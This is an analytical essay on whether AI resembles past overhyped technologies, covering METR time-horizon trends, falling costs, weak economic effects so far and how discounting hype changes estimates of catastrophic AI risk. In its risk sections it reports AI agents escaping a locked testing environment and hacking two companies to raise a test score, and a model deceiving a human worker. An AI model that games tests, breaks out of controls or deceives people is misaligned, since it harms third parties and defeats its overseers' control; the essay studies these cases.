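Impressive evidence can do little to distinguish successful technologies from disappointing ones, because the likelihood ratio depends on how rare the evidence is among the disappointments. Excited newspaper coverage and backing from well-known investors each have a ratio near 1 if both groups get them equally often.

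A forecaster can multiply ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. A model that gets better and cheaper will also gain users, so ratios of 3 for ability, price and popularity do not combine into a ratio of 27. A forecaster who chose a prior near 20% because AI is a computing technology has already partly counted falling costs, since they are one reason forecasts about computing did well.

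### Longer tasks and harder problems

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, which it calls the model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model when the paper was published had a horizon of about an hour.

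Progress has since sped up. In January METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, and said it had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer tasks and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days.

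Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. It was therefore much easier for AI to progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. This weakens the early part of METR's trend more than the recent part, because the best models passed 30 minutes before 2026.

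AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes two of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the problem about the equations of fluid flow. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

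Even good forecasters did not expect such fast progress. Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025.

AI models now quickly reach high scores on difficult tests. When Epoch AI released the hardest level of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles on which leading models had scored under 1% in March 2026. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the software around the model. In November a newer version scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard one.

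In *「超知能」近づく？*, a September 2026 essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, the AI critics Gebru and Bender call the summer's news hype. They argue that the mathematical results were less novel than they looked and that AI hacking incidents mostly revealed poor security. Poor security may explain why some attacks were easy. But the essay came out before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years.

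### Cheaper every year

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, faster than the cost of any other transformative technology has fallen. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

How quickly an existing AI ability gets cheaper depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on one set of competition mathematics problems to 1,000-fold on other measures. The newest abilities stay expensive, and developers keep spending more to create them. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

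However, older AI abilities do become cheap enough for almost anyone. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best freely available models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less.

A steep fall in cost does not guarantee a transformation. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2011, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Researchers benefited enormously, but it was still hard to know what to do with the results, and the promised revolution in personalised medicine has reached few patients.

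### The flops at the same age

To be fair to the earlier technologies, the table compares them with AI at the same age, four years into each boom. The starting points are the US nanotechnology programme of 2000, the first mass buying of cryptocurrency in 2017, the Oculus crowdfunding campaign in 2012 and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

| Technology and year | Progress towards the promise | Cost |
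|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, 2004 | Researchers had placed and bonded single molecules, but nobody had built an assembler | No assembler to price |
| Cryptocurrency, 2021 | Bitcoin still handled about seven payments a second | Average fee above $50 at busy times |
| Virtual reality, 2016 | Far better pictures and head tracking than in the 1990s | $399–799 a headset, compared with nearly $10,000 in the late 1980s |
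| Generative AI, 2026 | Length of tasks doubling about every 3.6 months | Cost of a given score falling about 13-fold a year |

Nanotechnology and Bitcoin had nothing comparable. Developers built blockchains faster than Bitcoin's, but few people used them for everyday payments. Virtual reality is the closest match, since headsets got better and cheaper. But their price fell only about 33-fold between the late 1980s and the $299 Quest 2 of 2020, less than AI's average price drop over two years.

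AI's own past disappointments are a better warning than those of other hyped technologies. Watson beat the champions at *Jeopardy!* and then failed in hospitals, so a system can excel at a hard test and still underdeliver. Current AI systems differ from the earlier disappointments in that they keep improving on many kinds of task at once, and far more people use them than ever used cryptocurrency. Their main weakness resembles Watson's, in that they do worse where answers are hard to check.

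### Work that nobody can check automatically

Developers train models on mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a computer can check. This method is hard to apply when success is poorly defined or takes years to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration since 2024, when developers released the first "reasoning" models, but adds that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

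The evidence from open-ended work supports that warning:

- METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.
- Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work in November 2026. None met the standard it expects of employees, including the two that lead its index of test scores.
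- Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers that leading AI agents had written.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing forecasts that extend METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. The forecasts implied that the best models in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

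Part of that gap comes from the forecasts rather than METR's measurements. METR's 27 hours is for 50% reliability. In 2025 its 80% horizons were about a fifth as long, which would give a little over five hours, still roughly thirty times what the two companies reported. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees give to AI may be impossible, which would lower the companies' figures. Even so, a person who expects to hand over a 27-hour job without checking on it will be badly disappointed.

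The evidence on both sides suggests a likelihood ratio nearer to 10 than to 3 for the claim that AI will change how most people live or work. None of the sceptics' usual examples improved so quickly at so many tasks. AI is weak at open-ended work, but that still leaves writing, programming, tutoring and search, which take up a large share of office workers' time. The ratio is a judgement, since nobody has counted how many disappointing technologies improved this fast. From a prior of 12%, any ratio above about 7 makes such a change more likely than not.

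### Output and jobs

AI has had little visible effect on the economy as a whole, apart from the money companies spend on building it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is about the average since 1947, and at the low end of the range for the past two years. Total output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, according to the government's revised estimate. Investment in AI was part of the reason, but building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone finds a good use for it.

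Job losses from AI are also small so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs that month. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers laid off or dismissed roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month of 2024, so AI's share is around 0.3%. The count is rough because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or replace departing staff with AI without announcing it.

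These figures count only slightly against AI, because successful technologies such as electricity were also slow to affect national statistics. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. Suppose that 95 in 100 disappointing technologies and 80 in 100 transformative ones would leave the economy looking this ordinary after four years. The likelihood ratio would then be about 0.84, which would lower a 58% estimate to about 53%.

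The same figures are stronger evidence against predictions of rapid change. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The forecast runs to 2030, so it could still prove right, but unemployment has not yet begun to rise toward that range.

### Do institutions set the pace?

In April 2025, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered an explanation for the slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" for technologies such as electricity and the internet, which transformed society through gradual adoption. They contrast this view with treating AI as a separate species that acts on its own. A business that wants to use a new ability has to find or build a product, reorganise its work and satisfy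 regulators, and each step takes time however capable the model is.

Many readers took the essay *AI as Normal Technology* as a prediction that AI would stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that anyone who came round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing had probably misunderstood it. Their argument is about adoption, so rapid progress in AI does not refute it.

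In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues, including Rishi Bommasani, stated their view more plainly. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will limit the speed of change more than technology will. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so cures will arrive slowly unless regulators find faster ways to test them. They criticise both people who treat such obstacles as irrelevant and people who treat them as permanent.

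This position holds that AI will transform society and disputes only how soon, so it rejects the conclusion of the argument from past hype. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong in May 2026, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor make good points about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption, but argues that they use those points to understate AI's impact.

A stronger reply is that AI may speed up its own development. After eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, METR staff concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or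 3 times, and guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Including other developers' models lowers the measured speed-up from 1.9 to 1.4 times.

Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

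Faster research would not by itself refute Kapoor and colleagues, since a better model does not shorten a clinical trial. It would matter if AI also became good enough to do the slow parts of adoption, such as redesigning a company's work or simulating a drug's effects reliably enough to satisfy regulators. Those tasks are mostly open-ended, so the disagreement depends largely on whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones. So far it has done so only partly.

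### Claims the class can still discount

Some sceptical claims no longer fit the evidence. Storm's claim that generative AI had peaked was wrong within months. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis contradicts the claim that language models can only repeat what people have already worked out. Comparisons with crypto that assume AI has no use beyond speculation also fail, because many people use it and pay for it.

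The record of past hype is still a good reason to distrust predicted dates for AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most optimistic member of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would exist before 2029. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, all the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expected it in 2027. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but a date that moves this far because of one assessment should have wide error bars in both directions.

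Williams makes a similar distinction. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that enthusiasts are wrong about the speed and scale of change, and that they are probably right about its direction. A base rate from technologies that mostly missed their deadlines supports doubts about speed and scale well.

Revenue forecasts should be discounted in the same way, because a useful technology can still earn less than its investors expect, as OpenAI's missed target in November showed.

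Claims about particular products need the closest checking. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that students often build simple operating systems as coursework, and that Google hadn't released the code or the logs. They still counted the experiment as evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck.

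## Does discounting AI hype lower or raise estimates of AI risk?

Discounting AI hype can lower or raise an estimate of AI risk, because the risk depends on several probabilities and the discount affects them differently. Risk here means the chance of a catastrophe, such as AI killing a large share of humanity or people permanently losing control of it.

### Splitting the risk

A forecaster needs three numbers: the chance that AI becomes transformative (*p*), the chance of catastrophe if it does (*c*), and the chance of catastrophe if it does not (*h*). The third is necessary because AI could do great harm without transforming society, for example if an army trusted a faulty system with its missiles. The total is

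risk = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | *p* | *c* | *h* | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 50% | 10% | 0.5% | 5.25% |
| Forecaster discounts the hype | 20% | 10% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Everyone discounts it and takes fewer precautions | 20% | 30% | 0.5% | 6.4% |

Cutting *p* from 50% to 20% more than halves the risk. In the last row, governments and companies share the forecaster's doubts and prepare less, so a catastrophe becomes three times as likely if AI does transform society, and the total risk rises above the starting estimate. The break-even value of *c* is about 24%, so complacency would have to more than double *c* to cancel out the discount. One forecaster's private doubts do not make AI more dangerous, so that could happen only if doubt spread widely and precautions made a large difference.

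A forecaster can also discount for hype twice by mistake. The earlier estimate of about 53% for AI already includes the record of past hype, so cutting it to 20% because past technologies disappointed would count that record twice.

The value of *c* depends on what the forecaster means by "transformative." AI that changes how most people work, as the internet did, may be unable to overpower anyone, so *c* should be lower for it than for AI that surpasses people at nearly everything.

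### If AI turns out weaker than promised

The simplest argument for lowering the estimate is that less capable AI can do less damage. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces two warnings from that year, the "AI 2027" scenario and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to the reasoning of I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom. The three steps in that reasoning are rapid self-improvement, superintelligence, and goals that are lethal to people. If each step had a 50% chance given the one before, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. Lowering only the first step to 20% would reduce that to 5%.

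The arithmetic is sound, but doubts about the first step are harder to defend than they were in 2025, since METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Not every catastrophe requires the whole chain, either. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists other fears, including people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple critical infrastructure. Those require capable AI, but not AI that improves itself or has its own goals.

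### Are the warnings hype too?

Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that both depends on a technology's hype and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their sellers promise, gives the example of early proposals to use the European Union's AI Act to ban "emotion AI", software that supposedly reads people's feelings. These proposals focused on the mass manipulation of emotions. Campaigners later redirected attention to the harm the unreliable software was already doing. Belsunces Gonçalves applies the related phrase "wishful worries" to existential risk, arguing that imagined threats overshadow current problems. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in 2024 that critical researchers often study fashionable technologies that few people use yet and neglect the ones causing harm now.

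Vinsel faulted critics for repeating promoters' claims. A stronger accusation is that AI companies spread fear of AI themselves. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists several ways they could benefit: talk of extinction makes their products look powerful, attracts investment, gives them influence over regulation, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch".

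Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines system cards, which companies publish with new models to describe their tests and failures. GPT-4's system card includes a famous story about the model deceiving a human worker but omits the prompts and help that people had given it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute is similarly suspicious of Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release, and argues that calling its own product dangerous helps a company avoid regulation.

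In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and with the nuclear industry, which always played down its dangers. He thinks AI executives found it more useful to direct politicians' attention to future disasters. In September 2023, the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised its voluntary rules. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

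The journalist Garrison Lovely tested the marketing explanation in The Obsolete Newsletter in late 2024. If fear of extinction helped technology companies, he reasoned, most of their leaders would encourage it. He found that they usually did the opposite:

- Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI.
- Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical".
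- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has profited more than almost any other company from the boom, compared AI to a microwave oven.

Lovely also found that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei became more cheerful as their companies grew. In 2015 Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but his September 2024 essay on the future of AI didn't mention extinction. A commenter replied that Altman was behaving like someone who had used fear to win support for OpenAI and dropped it once safety became expensive. Lovely largely agreed that this might explain Altman's behavior, but guessed that Altman had believed his 2015 warning.

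Even if companies warn about AI risk as a form of marketing, that is only a reason to ignore their warnings. A warning that a company would issue whether or not the danger was real has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should neither raise nor lower the estimate of risk.

### What staff and incidents added in 2026

Warnings are stronger evidence when making them goes against the speaker's own interests. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned after four months as a researcher at Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and still works there, backed Coxon in a public post. According to Axios, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Many people called his post either a blunder or fear marketing,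 because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

The political response makes marketing a less likely explanation for the warnings about AI risk, because if they were meant to keep regulators away, they had stopped working. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) reports that AI companies were panicking about public hostility and feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence, and Senator Ted Cruz, who usually stresses the need to beat China, said AI needed guardrails.

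Staff have also warned anonymously. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely and that some want to stop training new ones. OpenAI told her it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. A company that cannot sell a model gains some mystique but loses the revenue the model would have brought in.

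These warnings still need some discounting. Many safety researchers took their jobs because they were already worried, and they work with colleagues who agree with them, so twenty such opinions carry much less weight than twenty independent ones. But they also see models weeks or months before the public does, so some of their alarm may come from evidence that outsiders lack.

Incidents are evidence about AI risk whether or not anyone's claims about AI are sincere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, and in November California sued the company over the attack. METR investigated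 and found that about 700 agents had taken part.

The attack is good evidence that AI systems can defeat the controls their developers rely on, which is a reason to raise *c*. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents were trying to get a better score and showed no sign of aiming to harm anyone.

### Past technology scares

Another argument for lowering the estimate is that people always fear new technology. The investor Sarah Guo made this argument at a conference in 2024, saying that people had once considered "everything from trains to electricity" the end of the world.

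No credible expert seems to have argued that trains, electricity or civilian nuclear power would wipe out humanity. People feared trains and electricity for other reasons. Victorian doctors speculated that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers demanded that companies bury their overhead wires after a lineman, John Feeks, died on them in 1889. Thomas Edison spread fear of alternating current, which his rival George Westinghouse sold, but called the direct current in his own systems safe.

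In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists checked and agreed that it was safe. AI researchers have reached no such agreement about AI, and some of the most respected are worried. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%.

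The other scare was the "millennium bug", the fear that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong, partly because programmers had spent years fixing the problem. But some countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, so nobody knows exactly how much of the danger was imaginary and how much the repairs averted.

People worried about AI have also made mistakes. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed strict controls on models trained with more than 10²³ calculations. Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download, and it caused no disaster. But the proposal was a precaution, not a prediction of catastrophe, and hardly any prominent warning about AI has named a date that has since passed. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years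 away, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2043.

Some past warnings also came true, such as doctors' warnings in the 1920s that leaded petrol would poison the public. Nobody has counted the true warnings along with the false ones, so the claim that technology scares usually prove false has the same weakness as Eden's list of flops.

### Cheap power failed and the bomb did not

The record of heavily hyped technologies mostly covers promised benefits, so it is weak evidence about dangers. Nuclear technology, for example, fell short of its promised benefits but still proved dangerous. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Twelve years later, American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. When Lewis Strauss promised electricity too cheap to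 meter in 1954, the United States had just tested a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. The cheap electricity never came, but nine countries now have about 12,000 nuclear warheads.

High costs were the main reason nuclear power fell short, but they did little to stop nuclear weapons. Reactors and bombs use the same physics, but a reactor has to sell electricity for decades at a price that competes with gas and coal, while a bomb has to work once, for a government willing to pay almost anything.

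Something similar may hold for AI. Companies are slow to adopt it partly because it makes mistakes, but mistakes matter less to an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose an AI system breaks into a particular kind of network in only 1% of attempts. That success rate would be too low for most business tasks, yet the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A forecaster who sees poor returns on AI investment should therefore lower expectations of profit more than expectations of harm.

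Predicted dangers can also fail to materialise. Grey goo never appeared, and nuclear weapons have not ended civilisation, though several close calls suggest that luck played a part. The nuclear case shows only that a technology's disappointing commercial record is weak evidence that it is safe.

### Extinction and past inventions

Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the risk of extinction directly from past inventions. He went through the online timeline he had used for transformative inventions, looking for ones that people at the time might reasonably have feared would cause extinction. None of them caused extinction, so he estimated the chance of extinction within fifty years of such an invention at between 0.61% and 6.33%.

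The range comes from how he counted. With his Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior and *n* threatening inventions but no extinctions, the estimate is

1 / (2 + 2*n*)

Counting each invention separately gives 81 inventions and a risk estimate of 0.61%. Inferring the number from the share of today's emerging technologies that seem to threaten extinction gives only about seven inventions and a risk estimate of about 6%.

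The choice of prior matters far more for extinction than it did for transformation, because there are no extinctions in the data and the calculation includes only the half an extinction that the prior adds. With no extinctions in *n* cases, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior gives an estimate of *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*). The table compares three priors.

| Prior | Before any cases | 7 inventions, no extinction | 81 inventions, no extinction |
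|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.3% | 0.61% |
| Laplace's rule, or Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.13% | 0.012% |

With seven inventions, the highest estimate is almost ninety times the lowest. We can't tell from history which is right, because even if the true rate were 48.7% per invention, there would be about a 1% chance that none of the seven caused an extinction.

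Freitas-Groff thinks his figures are probably too high, because they start from even odds and ignore that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Survivorship bias, however, pushes the figures down, because no forecaster would be alive to count an invention that had killed everyone.

He gives more weight to another reference class, the arrival of a much more intelligent species. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans spread across the world. But he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven great ape species, and dividing 50% by eight gives about 6%. Across all his reference classes, estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

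His figures for inventions are estimates of *c*, but only for extinction. If *p* is 50% and *h* is 0.5%, they give a total risk of 0.56% to 3.4%. Catastrophes that leave survivors, such as a permanent loss of control, would add to that.

### Races, misplaced trust and missed dates

Hype can also raise the risk itself by changing what people do. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that exaggerated talk of imminent AGI made governments covet the technology, overstated the importance of a race with China, and encouraged armies to use unreliable systems in war. He blames people who warn about AI as well as people who sell it, because both told governments that it would soon be enormously powerful.

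Some of the people in the race agree that it is dangerous. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison (2026) reports that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and that competitive pressure was one of their concerns. Nolan (2026) notes that they want the tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Hype that sends more money into such a race raises *c*, because each company has less time to test its systems.

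Misplaced trust raises *h* instead. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* warns that hype discourages people from questioning a technology and makes its risks seem distant. If trust in faulty systems quadrupled *h* to 2%, the sceptical forecaster's total in the first table would rise from 2.4% to 3.6%. For the total to return to 5.25%, *h* would have to reach about 4%, eight times its starting value. That seems unlikely if *h* counts only catastrophes. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* expects a crisis to come from people overestimating AI, but a crash that puts millions of people out of work is far less severe than a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity.

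Missed dates could do more damage, by discrediting sound warnings. Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry when one of the scenario's creators moved its date back. A one-year delay is almost no evidence about whether the danger is real, but officials who feel misled may ignore the next warning. In this case that would have been premature, because the group's forecasters returned to 2027 after METR's assessment of Anthropic.

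So far, the public has not tired of repeated warnings about AI. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in two days, and Coxon's resignation post passed 100 million within days (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to growing anger about data centres, and points out that a claim can spread because people keep repeating it, whether or not it is true. The size of a warning's audience is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy, and attention driven by the data-centre dispute could fade when the dispute does.

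Warnings about AI can also be justified even if their predicted dates are doubtful. A commenter on the post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* accepts that effective altruists overestimate how soon AGI will come and will lose some credibility for it, but argues that even a 10% chance that current methods lead to AGI is enough to justify work on safety. With *p* at 10% and the other starting numbers unchanged, the total risk is 1.45%, far more than passengers would accept from an airliner.
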